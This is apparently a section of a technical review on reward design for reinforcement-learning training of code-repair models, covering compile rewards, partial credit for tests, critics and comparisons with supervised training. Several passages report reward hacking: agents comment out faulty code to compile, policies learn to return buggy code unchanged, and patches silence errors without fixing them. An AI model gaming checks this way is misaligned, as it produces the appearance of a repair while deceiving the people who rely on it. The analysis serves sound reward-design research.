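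A compilation reward may not even raise the compilable rate. In *NKI-Agent*, Tang, Huan and colleagues (2026) used GRPO with a pass/fail reward to train a model to write kernels, which are small, performance-critical programs, for Amazon's AI chips. Their abstract describes this as a compilation reward, but the reward in the method section is +1 for a correct kernel and -0.5 for a failure. The compilable rate stayed at 10–15% through 200 training steps. The model then solved 26 of 150 tasks with tools, compared with 31 after supervised training alone. If one attempt in eight succeeds, 59% of groups of four contain no successes and provide no training signal for GRPO.

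### Broken builds without tests

The most detailed study of build repair is Li and colleagues' 2026 study of weak feedback. They use the term for a signal that checks a necessary but not sufficient condition for success. They began with 12,618 failed C and C++ builds from a company's internal system, none of which had tests they could run. Filtering left 1,110 bugs for training and 400 for evaluation. The median project has more than 1,300 source files, and the median fix changes three lines in one file.

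Developers often mix a fix with unrelated changes, so Li and colleagues had a language model cut each developer's patch down to the necessary lines, then recompiled the project to check that the result still worked. This shortened patch is the reference, which the agent never sees. The agent gets the error log and recent changes to the affected files, and has up to 50 steps to read, edit and compile before it submits.

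With a reward for compilation alone, the share of patches that compiled rose sharply early in training and then fell back. The share that both compiled and matched the reference in meaning stayed flat or dropped slightly. The agent also got worse at making text replacements that the editing tool could apply.

Li and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts such as commenting out the faulty code. That explains why repairs didn't improve, but it's less clear why the compilable rate fell, since deleting code almost always made the program compile in Sun and colleagues' experiment. Project size is one plausible reason. Deleting a function from a short program usually removes the error, but in a large project other files may still call the function. The decline in editing skill could also have contributed.

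### Partial credit for compiling

Li and colleagues' main reward gives a patch 0 if it doesn't compile, 0.5 if it compiles but doesn't match the reference patch in meaning, and 1 if it does both. Kimi-K2.5, a large language model, receives the error and both patches and judges whether the patches would make the program behave the same way. A repair can therefore earn full reward even if it looks nothing like the reference.

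GRPO compares each reward with others for the same bug, so the effect of these levels depends on how the other patches score. Suppose that in a group of eight patches, four don't compile, three compile through a shortcut, and one is correct. The table gives the advantage of each kind of patch under three rewards.

| Reward | Doesn't compile | Shortcut | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for compiling | -1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
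| 0, 0.5 or 1 | -0.90 | +0.54 | +1.98 |
| 1 only if correct | -0.38 | -0.38 | +2.65 |

Under the three-level reward, training still makes the shortcut more likely, though by less than the correct repair. If a group has four failures, four shortcuts and no correct repair, the shortcuts get an advantage of +1, the same as under a compile-only reward. Training makes shortcuts less likely only when most patches compile. In a group of four shortcuts and four correct repairs, for example, the shortcuts get -1. The middle level therefore teaches the model to write patches that compile first, and discourages shortcuts once the model also finds correct repairs.

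Li and colleagues tested the middle level by taking a partly trained model and continuing its training in two ways. The model repaired 48.0% of the 400 evaluation bugs with the three-level reward and 47.5% with the strict reward, which gives 1 only for a correct patch. Partial credit for compiling therefore led to only two more repairs, though the compilable rate was 2 percentage points higher. However, both runs shared early training that used the three-level reward, and partial credit should help most at that stage. A strict reward from the start might have done worse.

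### Scores for individual steps

GRPO gives every step in a repair session the same advantage, whether it is a crucial edit or a needless rereading of a file. Li and colleagues therefore had Kimi-K2.5 score every tool call from 0 to 1, with high scores for useful edits and compilation checks and low scores for rereading a file. The scores apply only to sessions whose patch compiles, and they change how much each step counts but not how sessions rank against one another.

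For example, a session with three steps of equal length that score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 has an average score of 0.6. If the session's advantage is positive, dividing each score by the average gives the steps weights of 1.5, 1 and 0.5, so the best step is reinforced most. If the advantage is negative, the weights become 0.5, 1 and 1.5, so the worst step is penalized most.

When training continued from the same partly trained model, step scores raised the repair rate from 48.0% to 53.0% and shortened the average session from 23.5 steps to 17.0. They also raised the share of patches that compiled by 3.5 points. Over all of training, the repair rate rose from 38.5% to 53.5%. At the end, about 90% of patches compiled, so more than a third of all patches still compiled without repairing the bug.

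The five-point gain is unlikely to be due to the choice of evaluation bugs (p ≈ 0.006), but each version was trained only once. The gain also can't be credited to the compiler, because the model that scores the steps is given the reference patch. Its scores therefore add information about the right answer, much as supervised training does.

All the repair rates in the study depend on Kimi-K2.5, which judged patches for both the training reward and the final evaluation. Li and colleagues had people check 400 compilable patches from four trained models, and its verdicts matched theirs on 90%. Kimi-K2.5 was slightly lenient, accepting 24 patches that people rejected and rejecting 16 that they accepted. Of the 24, 11 silenced the error message without fixing its cause. Correcting for these errors lowers the repair rates of 48.0% and 53.0% to 45.5% and 51.7%. The check didn't include the untrained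 model, so its repair rate of 38.5% is less certain.

### Could a denser token signal replace the step scores?

Cross-entropy gives every token its own error signal, while a reward covers a whole session. Li and colleagues tried to add some token-level feedback through distillation, in which one model learns to match another's token probabilities. The teacher was the same model, given a short description of the reference patch's repair strategy. They subtracted a penalty from the reward when the model's token probabilities differed from the teacher's.

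Two variants repaired about 35% and 36% of the bugs, fewer than the untrained model (38.5%) and the three-level reward alone (about 48%). Fewer of their patches compiled, too, at about 75% and 77% compared with 88%.

In the first variant, the hinted version generated the training sessions. The model learned to submit early, after about 12 steps instead of 21, often with the repair unfinished. In the second, the model generated its own sessions, and its choices became almost deterministic. Only about 60% of its text replacements worked, compared with 81% for the model trained without distillation.

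Li and colleagues' explanation is that a few decisions determine whether a repair succeeds, such as which line to edit and when to stop, while most tokens are file paths, formatting and commentary. Matching the teacher on every token spreads the training signal across all of them. Their penalty also grew with the length of the session, which distorted the comparison between rollouts. This is evidence against adding a token penalty to the reward, but it doesn't rule out plain cross-entropy on successful sessions, which has no teacher to match and no penalty that changes the reward.

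### When the build machine fails

A compile reward is objective only if the compiler can run normally. Suppose all eight patches in a group are correct, but the machine runs out of memory while compiling one of them. If that patch gets 0 and the others get 1, its advantage is -2.65 and theirs is +0.38, so training would strongly discourage a correct repair because of a hardware problem.

Li and colleagues exclude such rollouts from the update, along with those where the container failed to start or compilation timed out. If the model itself fails, by repeating itself endlessly or making more than five tool calls at once, they stop the session and penalise only its last step. They also limit how many compilations run at the same time, so that a queue of builds doesn't cause timeouts.

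Their fix isn't complete, because an excluded rollout still counts as a 0 in the group's average. In the example, the seven other patches would keep their advantage of +0.38, even though they all scored the same. Mishra and colleagues instead give the failed run the average score of the valid ones. All eight would then score 1, so the group would correctly produce no update.

Neither study measures how much these precautions add to the final repair rate. Li and colleagues kept all of theirs on in every experiment because training often collapsed in early trials when they switched any one off.

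## How should test results be turned into a score?

A test run produces a list of passes and failures, but a policy gradient needs one number for each patch. The simplest score is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Researchers have also tried many forms of partial credit, mostly so that a model can learn from failed attempts. Partial credit is riskier in repair than in writing programs from scratch, because a faulty program usually already passes most of its tests.

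### A patch that passes nine tests out of ten

Suppose the `largest` method has ten tests. One uses {-3, -7}, which exposes the bug. Another uses {5}, and the other eight use longer arrays that contain a positive number. A model generates the patch `int best = numbers[1];`. This fixes the bug, because the search for the largest number can start from any element, but it crashes on {5}, which has no second element. Both the patch and the original faulty method compile and pass nine of the ten tests, with the original failing only on {-3, -7}.

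The table shows three ways of scoring both. The last column uses the reward that Le and colleagues used for CodeRL, which is -1.0 for a compile error, -0.6 for a runtime error, -0.3 for a failed test and +1.0 for passing every test.

| Second line of the method | Tests passed | All or nothing | Fraction passed | CodeRL's ladder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `int best = number[0];` | Doesn't compile | 0 | 0 | -1.0 |
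| `int best = 0;` (unchanged) | 9 | 0 | 0.9 | -0.3 |
| `int best = numbers[1];` | 9, crashes on one | 0 | 0.9 | -0.6 |
| `int best = numbers[0];` | 10 | 1 | 1 | +1.0 |

Under the all-or-nothing reward, a patch that is one character away from the reference but crashes during testing gets the same score as one that doesn't compile. Scoring by the fraction of tests passed gives the patch 0.9, but it also gives 0.9 to the unchanged buggy code. The ladder ranks the patch below the unchanged code, because it scores a crash lower than a wrong answer.

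Returning the code unchanged is easy, so under the fraction a model can collect most of the reward without attempting a repair. Suppose GRPO samples eight patches, of which two don't compile, five leave the bug in place and one is correct. Their advantages are:

| Patch | All or nothing | Fraction passed | CodeRL's ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't compile (2) | -0.38 | -1.73 | -1.19 |
| Bug unchanged (5) | -0.38 | +0.53 | +0.02 |
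| Correct (1) | +2.65 | +0.78 | +2.27 |

When the score is the fraction of tests passed, training makes the model more likely to return the faulty method unchanged. The five unchanged copies together get 3.4 times as much positive advantage as the repair. Subtracting the faulty method's score of 0.9 from every score wouldn't help, because the group's average would fall by the same amount.

Giving partial credit only to patches that pass a Fail-to-Pass test would work better. `numbers[1]` would then keep its 0.9, and the unchanged method would get 0. RewardRepair used a blunter fix and gave unchanged code the lowest score.

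The argument for partial credit is strongest when no sampled patch is correct, because an all-or-nothing reward then produces no update. Dai, Wu and colleagues, in *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation*, cite a similar lack of signal as their reason for scoring code line by line. But if every patch in the group either doesn't compile or leaves the bug in place, both the fraction and the ladder push the model towards the patches that leave the bug in place.

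How the score rises with each passing test also matters. In *Automatic Unit Test Data Generation and Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Code Synthesis*, Gorinski, Zimmer and colleagues (2023) gave -10 to a program that doesn't compile and otherwise 50 times the square root of the fraction of tests passed. With ten tests, the first pass adds 15.8 points and the tenth adds 2.6. They wanted the step from no passing tests to one to count most, which makes sense for a model that writes code from scratch, but in repair the last test to pass is often the one that exposes the bug.

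A 300-million-parameter model was trained on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, using a reward based on test results and replaying correct programs from earlier in training. It solved 25.5% of the test problems on the first try, compared with 21.3% after supervised training and 24.2% with CodeRL's method. Because of the replay, the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward's shape. In a separate pair of runs, removing the replay lowered the first-try rate from 25.1% to 24.2% and the share of problems solved within 100 tries from 56.1% to 45.0%.

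### CodeRL's critic

The best-known ways to turn test results into a score date from 2022 to 2024 and come from program generation, in which a model writes a whole program from a description. They are mostly of historical interest now, because CodeRL, PPOCoder and RLTF used models whose first attempts solved only about 2% of the 5,000 test problems in APPS, a benchmark of interview and contest problems.

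A single reward for a whole program penalizes every token equally when the program fails, even if one stray space caused the failure. Le and colleagues therefore trained a second, smaller network, the critic, to predict which of the ladder's four outcomes a program would get. During reward training, the critic makes a prediction at every token, and the probability it gives to the outcome that actually occurred sets the weight of that token's update. If a program doesn't compile, and the critic gives "compile error" a probability of 0.2 at `int` and 0.9 at the undeclared name `number`, the penalty on `number` is 4.5 times the penalty on `int`.

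With the critic, the model solved 2.20% of the problems, compared with 1.62% when every token had equal weight. A simple rule that gave later tokens less weight reached 1.64%. Le and colleagues also compared the losses, starting each time from the model that their supervised stage had produced:

| Further training | CodeT5 | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00% | 1.12% |
| Cross-entropy | 1.50% | 1.10% |
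| Cross-entropy, also on the model's own samples | 1.76% | 1.12% |
| Reward | 1.64% | 1.18% |
| Cross-entropy and reward | 2.20% | 1.44% |

Training CodeT5 further on the reward alone made it worse than the starting model, which Le and colleagues attribute to vanishing gradients. Further cross-entropy training made it worse still, probably through overfitting. The third row treats every sampled program as correct, whether or not it passed the tests. Combining the reward with cross-entropy beat further cross-entropy training by 0.7 percentage points but beat the starting model by only 0.2, or 10 problems out of 5,000. Without the critic, the combination scored below the starting model.

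Gorinski and colleagues, however, found in preliminary experiments that a critic's scores for individual tokens didn't help and often made results worse. They attribute this to a mismatch, also present in CodeRL, between learning to judge complete programs from a summary of all their tokens and then having to score each token separately. Their own critic gives one score to the whole program and serves only as a baseline.

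### PPOCoder and RLTF

*Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Shojaee, Jain and colleagues, 2023) introduced PPOCoder, which keeps the ladder and adds two measures of similarity to the reference program. These are the share of the reference's syntax-tree fragments that appear in the new program, and the share of the reference's data-flow links that do, where a data-flow link records where a variable gets its value. PPOCoder also trains with PPO and penalises drift from the starting model.

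Each similarity score can add as much as 1 to the reward, while passing all the tests is worth only 1.3 more than failing one, so similarity can outweigh correctness. A program that fails a test but scores 0.9 on both similarity scores gets -0.3 + 1.8 = 1.5, while a correct program that scores 0.2 on both gets 1 + 0.4 = 1.4. This would be a serious problem in repair, where the faulty program is nearly identical to the reference.

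Shojaee and colleagues report that PPOCoder solved 1.74% of the APPS problems, up from 1.30% for CodeT5 with supervised training. The 1.30% figure is the one Le and colleagues gave for CodeT5 before they improved its pretraining. Their improved version reached 2.00% with supervised training alone, so some of PPOCoder's gain may depend on which version of CodeT5 it started from. The main test of the separate reward terms measured only how many of the model's Java-to-Python translations compiled. The compile signal helped a little, the syntax score helped more than the data-flow score, and all the terms together did best.

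When a program crashes or doesn't compile, the error message usually gives a line number, which the ladder ignores but *RLTF* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) uses. It penalises the tokens on that line by an extra 0.3 and scales the penalty up for short lines, so that a 10-token line in a 50-token program gets five times the weight per token. It penalises the whole program for errors not tied to one line, such as a timeout. For `number[0]`, the extra penalty would apply only to the faulty line. But the line that crashes isn't always the one that is wrong, and a program that runs but returns the wrong answer gives no line number.

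RLTF also adds a reward for the fraction of tests passed, running from -0.3 for none to 1 for all, so nine out of ten earns 0.87. Liu and colleagues added the parts one at a time:

| Training | Problems solved on the first try |
|---|---|
| Supervised only | 1.30% |
| With the ladder | 1.37% |
| With the ladder and error lines | 1.41% |
| With the ladder, error lines and fraction passed | 1.45% |

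The order is encouraging, but each step is a difference of only two to four problems out of 5,000. The size of the line penalty hardly mattered, since every value from 0.1 to 0.5 gave between 1.36% and 1.40%, compared with 1.31% for no penalty. Liu and colleagues also tested the released CodeRL model without its extra search at generation time, and it scored 1.30%, no better than their supervised baseline.

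### StepCoder

*StepCoder* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) keeps CodeRL's tiered rewards but changes the training tasks. If a program needs three conditional statements and the model gets each right 30% of the time, it gets all three right in only 2.7% of attempts. If it receives the correct program up to the last conditional, it succeeds in 30%. StepCoder therefore starts by giving the model most of the reference solution and asking it to finish. Once the model succeeds often enough, StepCoder moves the starting point back to earlier conditionals, until the model writes the whole program.

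The second change is to exclude tokens in unexecuted code from the update, as StepCoder does. In one APPS example, the test input executes only 75% of the reference solution, so a mistake in the rest couldn't have affected the result. In repair, excluding unexecuted code would stop a reward from reinforcing an untested branch in a patch, but it wouldn't discourage the branch either.

Dou and colleagues ran the most useful comparison of these designs. They removed problems with broken tests or solutions from APPS, then trained one 6.7-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct, in several ways. It solved 29.2% of the test problems before this training, 29.8% after supervised training and 31.7% after ordinary PPO.

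| Method | Addition to the ladder | Supervised → reward-trained, in its own paper | Result in StepCoder's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeRL | Critic's weight for each token | 2.00% → 2.20% | Not included |
| PPOCoder | Similarity to the reference | 1.30% → 1.74% | 32.1% |
| RLTF | Error lines and fraction passed | 1.30% → 1.45% | 32.7% |
| StepCoder | Partial solutions, no training on unexecuted code | 29.8% → 36.1% | 36.1% |

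PPOCoder's and RLTF's extra terms raised ordinary PPO's score by 0.4 and 1.0 points, or about 7 and 18 problems. These gains are so small that a second training run might reverse the order. StepCoder's lead is larger, and each of its two parts worked on its own, with partial solutions reaching 35.5% and skipping unexecuted code reaching 34.6%.

Supervised training on the same problems lowered the model's score on HumanEval, a separate set of Python problems, from 78.0% to 55.5%, while StepCoder raised it slightly to 78.7%. Giving the model part of the solution would probably help less with one-line repairs than with long patches, because a one-line repair has so little to reveal.

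### Scores for each line

More recent work has tried to judge a program while it is still incomplete. In *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025; not the RewardRepair group) built a reward model that scores a program after every line. To get training data, they had a larger model either break or harmlessly rewrite one line at a time in correct programs, then ran the tests to find which changes caused failures. BoostAPR applies a related idea to repair, assigning credit to each edited line.

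The reward model correctly classified 84% of the good lines in held-out data but only 65% of the bad ones, so about a third of the bad lines would be rewarded as good. Training on its scores produced small gains on an MBPP test set of 100 problems. The share solved on the first try rose from 18.0% to 18.7%, and the share solved within 80 tries rose from 60.3% to 63.8%.

A reward model that gave one score to the whole program did better than line-by-line scoring on the first try, at 20.1%, but worse with 80 tries, at 57.9%. Line-by-line scores may therefore help more with keeping solutions varied than with getting the first try right. The test had only 100 problems, so this evidence is weak, and it doesn't support the paper's claim that scoring each line is significantly better than scoring the whole program.

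### Rewards for writing tests

A score can't be better than the tests behind it, however it weights their results. In *RLEF*, the model sees its failures on a small public test set and can try again, but its reward depends on how the final program does on a fuller private set. Two studies from 2026 also train models to write tests, which is useful when a repair agent has to check its own work without seeing the official tests.

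In *EXECCRITIC*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) train one agent to write tests and another to write patches. A new test receives no reward unless it fails on the faulty project and passes on the reference repair. If it does both, they run it on up to eight other patches already labelled correct or incorrect using the official tests. The new test's balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct patches it accepts and the share of incorrect patches it rejects. The reward is 0.2 if balanced accuracy is below 0.8, 0.5 if it is at least 0.8 but below 1, and 1.0 if it is perfect. Submitting no valid test brings a penalty of 0.2.

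Suppose four labelled patches for `largest` start `best` at `numbers[0]`, `Integer.MIN_VALUE`, 1 and -3. Only the first two are correct. A test that expects -3 for {-3, -7} accepts both correct patches but only rejects one of the wrong ones, so its balanced accuracy is 0.75 and it earns 0.2. A test that expects -10 for {-10, -20} classifies all four correctly and earns 1.0. The same reward discourages tests that only one particular implementation can pass, because they reject correct alternatives.

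Partial credit is safer here than in the fraction-passed reward, because a test has to do its basic job before it can earn any. Training the test writer raised the share of its tests that failed on the faulty project and passed on the reference repair from 22.2% to 62.2%. Test quality also affects repair. An untrained repair agent fixed 61.2% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified without generated tests. Tests from the untrained test writer lowered that to 57.3%, while tests from GPT-5.6, a stronger model, raised it to 65.3%.

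After training, the repair agent fixed 68.3% on its own and 72.6% with the trained test writer. The 4.3-point gain also required more computation, since the agent could revise its patch up to five times.

Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, train one model to write both the patch and its test. A correct patch earns 3.0. Smaller terms reward a test that catches faulty variants of the patch, an edit in the right place and good working habits, such as reproducing the bug first. The best incorrect attempt scores 2.1 and the worst correct one scores 2.75, so, unlike in PPOCoder, partial credit can never lift an incorrect attempt above a correct one. An incorrect attempt can still get a positive advantage if the other attempts in its group scored lower.

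The reward also assigns credit to each assertion, meaning each separate check in a test. Every faulty variant is worth one unit (or another weight, depending on the type of fault), split equally among the assertions that catch it. Take a test with three assertions for `largest`, and three faulty variants:

| Faulty variant | {-10, -20} gives -10 | {-3, -7} gives -3 | {2, 9, 4} gives 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
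| Starts `best` at 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | – |
| Starts `best` at -3 | 1 | – | – |
| Returns `numbers[0]` | – | – | 1 |
| Share of the credit | 50% | 17% | 33% |

The middle assertion catches nothing that the others miss, so its tokens get the smallest bonus in the update. The bonus applies only if the whole attempt has a positive advantage and either the patch is correct or the test catches every variant. It doesn't account for whether an assertion also rejects correct patches. Only a separate penalty on the whole attempt discourages that.

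Mohsin and colleagues kept 270 SWE-bench Verified problems out of training. The model fixed 35.2% of them on the first try after supervised training and 43.0% after further reinforcement learning, a gain of about 21 problems. With the same reinforcement learning but no supervised training, it fixed 35.9%. The model's tests also improved, rejecting 87.4% of incorrect patches, up from 73.0%. Rewarding only correct patches produced about a third of the improvement in judging patches, so most of it came from rewarding the tests themselves.

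### Tested choices and inherited ones

Le and colleagues chose the ladder's numbers heuristically, and PPOCoder, RLTF and StepCoder reused them while experimenting with other parts of the training. When Liu and colleagues removed the ladder from the full RLTF reward, the score fell from 1.45% to 1.38%, but the other terms already covered much of the same information. In the build-repair study by Li and colleagues, the layered reward produced only two more repairs out of 400 than a strict one. Gorinski and colleagues explain why their reward uses a square root, but they don't vary it in their main experiments.

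StepCoder's two changes have the clearest support among the program-generation methods, since each improved on ordinary PPO with the same base model. The evidence on token-level critics conflicts, and the gains from error lines and the fraction of tests passed are too small to support firm conclusions. For repair, improving the tests has the best support, because Tao and colleagues held the repair agent fixed and found that its success rate rose and fell with the quality of the tests it received.

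A developer could reasonably start with a pass-or-fail reward. If too few attempts succeed for the model to learn, partial credit is worth trying, but it should be given only for progress on the failing test and should always be less than the reward for a correct patch. This advice is based on how the rewards work, not on a direct comparison of them on code repair.

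## Does adding a test reward improve on supervised training?

In the closest comparisons on code repair, models that trained with a test reward after supervised training fixed about 4 to 17 percentage points more bugs on the first attempt. It is less clear how much of this gain comes from the tests, because in one study a reward for resembling the developer's patch produced most of the same gain, and the reward-trained models usually had much more training than the supervised ones. Researchers also disagree about whether reward training teaches new repairs or makes a model more reliable at repairs it could already write.

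### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison of two training methods uses the same base model, the same training bugs, about the same amount of computing time, and the same test with the same number of attempts. Without these controls, differences in published scores can be misleading. *SWE-Master* lists three systems built from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with supervised training alone and run in the same agent framework, OpenHands. They fixed 20.6%, 38.0% and 57.6% of SWE-bench Verified. This spread must come largely from the training data, and it is wider than the effect of a reward in any of the studies below.

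It's easy to find pairs of papers in which supervised training scores higher, but the systems can differ in more than whether they used rewards. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) reports 57.5% for a supervised 32-billion-parameter model, while *BoostAPR* reached 40.7% with rewards and the same base model. The supervised model, however, works as an agent that can explore the project, while BoostAPR writes a single patch. *SWE-Lego* (2026) reached 52.6% by supervised training on Qwen3-32B, against 39.4% for SA-SWE, which applied reinforcement learning to the same model. But SWE-Lego learned from the recorded work of stronger agents.

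The number of attempts affects the score just as much. *SWE-RL* reports 41.0% when its model writes 500 patches per problem and uses generated tests to choose one, but 33.6% with 20 patches. *BoostAPR* describes its 40.7% as comparable to the higher score, although its model gets only one attempt.

A fair comparison also has to give both models the same amount of training. If the reward stage adds 50 hours, the supervised model should get another 50 hours of supervised training. RewardRepair's ablation also lacked this control.

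### One base model through every stage

BoostAPR's own experiments hold more constant than most. Every version starts from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and trains on SWE-Gym, a collection of real Python issues with working test environments. Every version then writes one patch per bug, and nobody cleans up the output before testing it. Training proceeds as follows:

1. The model trains with cross-entropy on the roughly 35% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's patches that pass the tests.
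2. The supervised model writes four patches per bug. Each gets a score for applying cleanly and for the share of tests it passes, minus a small penalty for long edits. A separate 7-billion-parameter model learns to predict this score.
3. PPO trains the repair model for 300 steps of 256 patches each, with the predicted score as the reward. Output that isn't a valid patch file gets a further penalty of up to 1.5.
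4. In the full version, another 7-billion-parameter model divides the reward among the edited lines.

PPO therefore optimises a prediction of the test results, which avoids running the test suite on 76,800 patches. On held-out data, the predictor ranks two patches correctly 82.4% of the time. It takes only the patch as input, not the bug report. When it was also given the full context, the finished repair model's score fell from 40.7% to 38.9%, perhaps because the predictor had learned which bugs were easy instead of which patches were good. A patch file includes the deleted lines and some surrounding code, but without the bug report, the predictor must partly be scoring patches by how much they resemble good patches in general.

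The table gives the percentage of bugs fixed on the first attempt. HumanEval-Java is a set of short functions with artificial bugs.

| Training | SWE-bench Verified | Defects4J | HumanEval-Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 | 11.3 | 64.0 |
| Supervised | 23.4 | 14.9 | 73.1 |
| Supervised, then GRPO | 36.1 | 16.4 | 75.2 |
| Supervised, then rejection sampling | 37.5 | 17.6 | 77.8 |
| Supervised, then PPO | 38.3 | 19.2 | 79.4 |
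| Supervised, then PPO with line credit | 40.7 | 24.8 | 84.5 |

On SWE-bench Verified, PPO added 14.9 points to the supervised model's score. Luck in training can't explain a gap that large, because three runs with different random seeds varied by only about 0.3 points. The same thing happened with two smaller base models, where PPO raised the score from 12.8% to 22.4% and from 17.1% to 28.6%. The gain also carried over to Java, although all the repair training used Python, but it shrank to 4.3 points on Defects4J.

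PPO followed supervised training and took much more computing. The paper reports that the supervised stage used 14 GPU-hours, including the time to generate Claude's demonstrations, and the reward stages used another 50. The results don't show what 50 more hours of supervised training would have achieved. Rejection sampling, which learns from the model's own successful patches, came within 0.8 points of PPO, so most of the improvement apparently didn't depend on how PPO uses the reward.

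### Credit for each edited line

BoostAPR's line model scores each block of edited lines and turns these scores into shares of the reward, rather than giving every part of a patch the same credit. Suppose a patch for `largest` corrects the starting value and rewrites a comment elsewhere, and the line model scores these edits 1 and 0. With BoostAPR's settings, the correction gets 88% of the reward and the comment 12%. If the whole patch has a predicted score of 0.8, the correction gets about 0.70 and the comment about 0.10.

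The line model learns from test runs. All the edits in a passing patch count as good. When a patch fails, the edits that appear in the stack trace (the list of function calls leading to the failure) count as bad. If the trace is too vague, a cruder rule marks whole functions as bad. In a manual check of 50 labels of each kind, people agreed with 82% of the stack-trace labels and 64% of the function-level ones.

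| How the reward is divided | SWE-bench Verified | Defects4J |
|---|---|---|
| One score for the patch | 38.3 | 19.2 |
| Equally among all tokens | 37.6 | 17.8 |
| By hunk (a group of nearby changes) | 39.1 | 21.3 |
| By program statement | 40.3 | 22.1 |
| By block of edited lines | 40.7 | 24.8 |

Line credit raised PPO's score on SWE-bench Verified by 2.4 points, or 12 problems. In one of the three runs, it fixed 30 problems that plain PPO missed and failed on 18 that plain PPO fixed. The paper reports p = 0.049 using McNemar's test, but the usual two-sided version gives about 0.08 on the same counts. The evidence is stronger on Defects4J, where line credit fixed 47 more bugs. Line credit also improved GRPO by 2.3 points on SWE-bench Verified and 3.7 on Defects4J. Using statements instead of edited lines made little difference on the Python problems, where the results differed by two fixes.

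### How much of the gain needs tests?

BoostAPR includes a control that separates the effect of reinforcement learning from the effect of test feedback. The control used PPO with a reward based on each patch's BLEU similarity to the reference patch instead of test results.

| Training | SWE-bench Verified | Defects4J |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 23.4 | 14.9 |
| PPO, similarity reward | 35.6 | 13.8 |
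| PPO, predicted test results | 38.3 | 19.2 |

On SWE-bench Verified, PPO gained 14.9 points with predicted test results as the reward and 12.2 with the similarity reward, so more than 80% of the improvement didn't require tests in the reward. Some of that improvement may come from better formatting, since a patch that won't apply can't pass any tests. On Defects4J, the similarity reward did slightly worse than supervised training alone, while the test-based reward did clearly better. Rewarding similarity to Python developers' patches may teach the model habits that are little use in Java. It also undervalues repairs that differ from the reference patch, and 41% of the bugs that BoostAPR fixed had patches that shared less than half their tokens with the reference.

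SWE-RL also rewards similarity and runs no tests, but it is a much larger experiment. It uses GRPO to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on bug fixes from GitHub. The similarity score runs from 0 to 1, and a patch in the wrong format gets -1. Because the code doesn't have to compile, the training data can come from projects that no longer build.

The researchers also trained a supervised model from the same Llama model and the same GitHub fixes. Llama wrote reasoning and edits for these fixes, and the researchers filtered its output using the developers' patches. They then mixed in general coding and conversation data. To test repair alone, they gave each model the files that needed changing and allowed one attempt at each SWE-bench Verified problem.

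| Model | Edits in the right format | Problems fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 12.2% | 5.4% |
| Supervised | 96.2% | 29.6% |
| Similarity reward | 95.6% | 34.8% |

The reward-trained model fixed 26 more problems than the supervised one, so reinforcement learning can beat supervised training even without running tests. But the comparison wasn't equal, because reward training sampled about 819,000 patches and the supervised model's training data covered other tasks besides repair.

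Much of the improvement over the original Llama's low score comes from learning to format edits correctly. About 44% of the original model's correctly formatted edits fixed the problem, compared with 31% for the supervised model and 36% for the reward-trained one. The original model wasn't necessarily better at repair, because it may have managed the format mainly on easy problems.

### Effects on other tasks

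SWE-RL's reward training used only repair problems, but the model also improved or held steady on other tasks. The figures for BigCodeBench-Hard and CRUXEval are averages of two versions of each test.

| Test | Original Llama | Supervised | Similarity reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (writing functions) | 76.2 | 73.2 | 79.9 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard (using libraries) | 28.8 | 25.0 | 28.8 |
| CRUXEval (predicting what code does) | 61.2 | 71.8 | 73.6 |
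| MATH, strict format | 63.2 | 54.0 | 73.7 |
| MATH, lenient format | 70.9 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 86.5 | 85.3 | 86.8 |

*SWE-RL* provides only weak evidence that supervised training damaged the model's general ability. It concludes that supervised training made the model worse on average, but that depends on strict maths scoring that counts correct answers in the wrong format as wrong. With lenient scoring, the supervised model averages 65.4 over the five kinds of task, slightly above the original model's 64.7. The reward-trained model still does best, at 68.5.

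### Agents that learn from real test runs

Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) tested execution rewards more directly in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as an agent that searches a project, edits files and runs commands. They first trained it once with cross-entropy on 6,548 of its own successful sessions. This raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 11.4% to 20.5%, partly by teaching it to format commands correctly.

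They then used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, with ten sessions per problem. The reward was 1 if a session's final patch passed the tests and 0 otherwise, minus a penalty for taking too many steps. The score rose to 35.7% with the same limit of about 65,000 tokens of context. A second round, with twice as much context and more steps, raised it to 39.0%. The first round also improved results on newer problems that weren't in the training data, from 22.5% to 36.5% on the May collection of the SWE-rebench benchmark and from 21.0% to 31.2% on the June collection.

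Here too, the reward-trained model had far more training. The cross-entropy stage made one pass through a fixed set of sessions, whereas reinforcement learning kept generating new ones as the model improved. The result is good evidence that the whole procedure works, but it doesn't show that a test reward works better than cross-entropy for the same amount of computing.

The gain from reinforcement learning was smaller for the stronger of two supervised models. SWE-Master gained 3.6 points, from 57.8% to 61.4%, while the model that Mohsin and colleagues trained to write patches and tests gained 7.8 points from a starting score of 35.2%. A strong supervised model leaves fewer easy improvements, but these studies differ in too many ways to establish a rule.

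Strong models can still improve on harder benchmarks. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 tasks with hidden tests. The reward was the share of target checks passed, or zero if the patch broke any existing behaviour that the tests covered. They did no supervised training of their own, and the model's first-attempt score rose from 60.1% to 64.8% on SWE-Bench Pro and from 31.0% to 43.4% on DeepSWE, two benchmarks outside the training set. They compared the model only with its starting point, so their results don't show whether supervised training on the same tasks would have done as well.

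### Learning to use error messages

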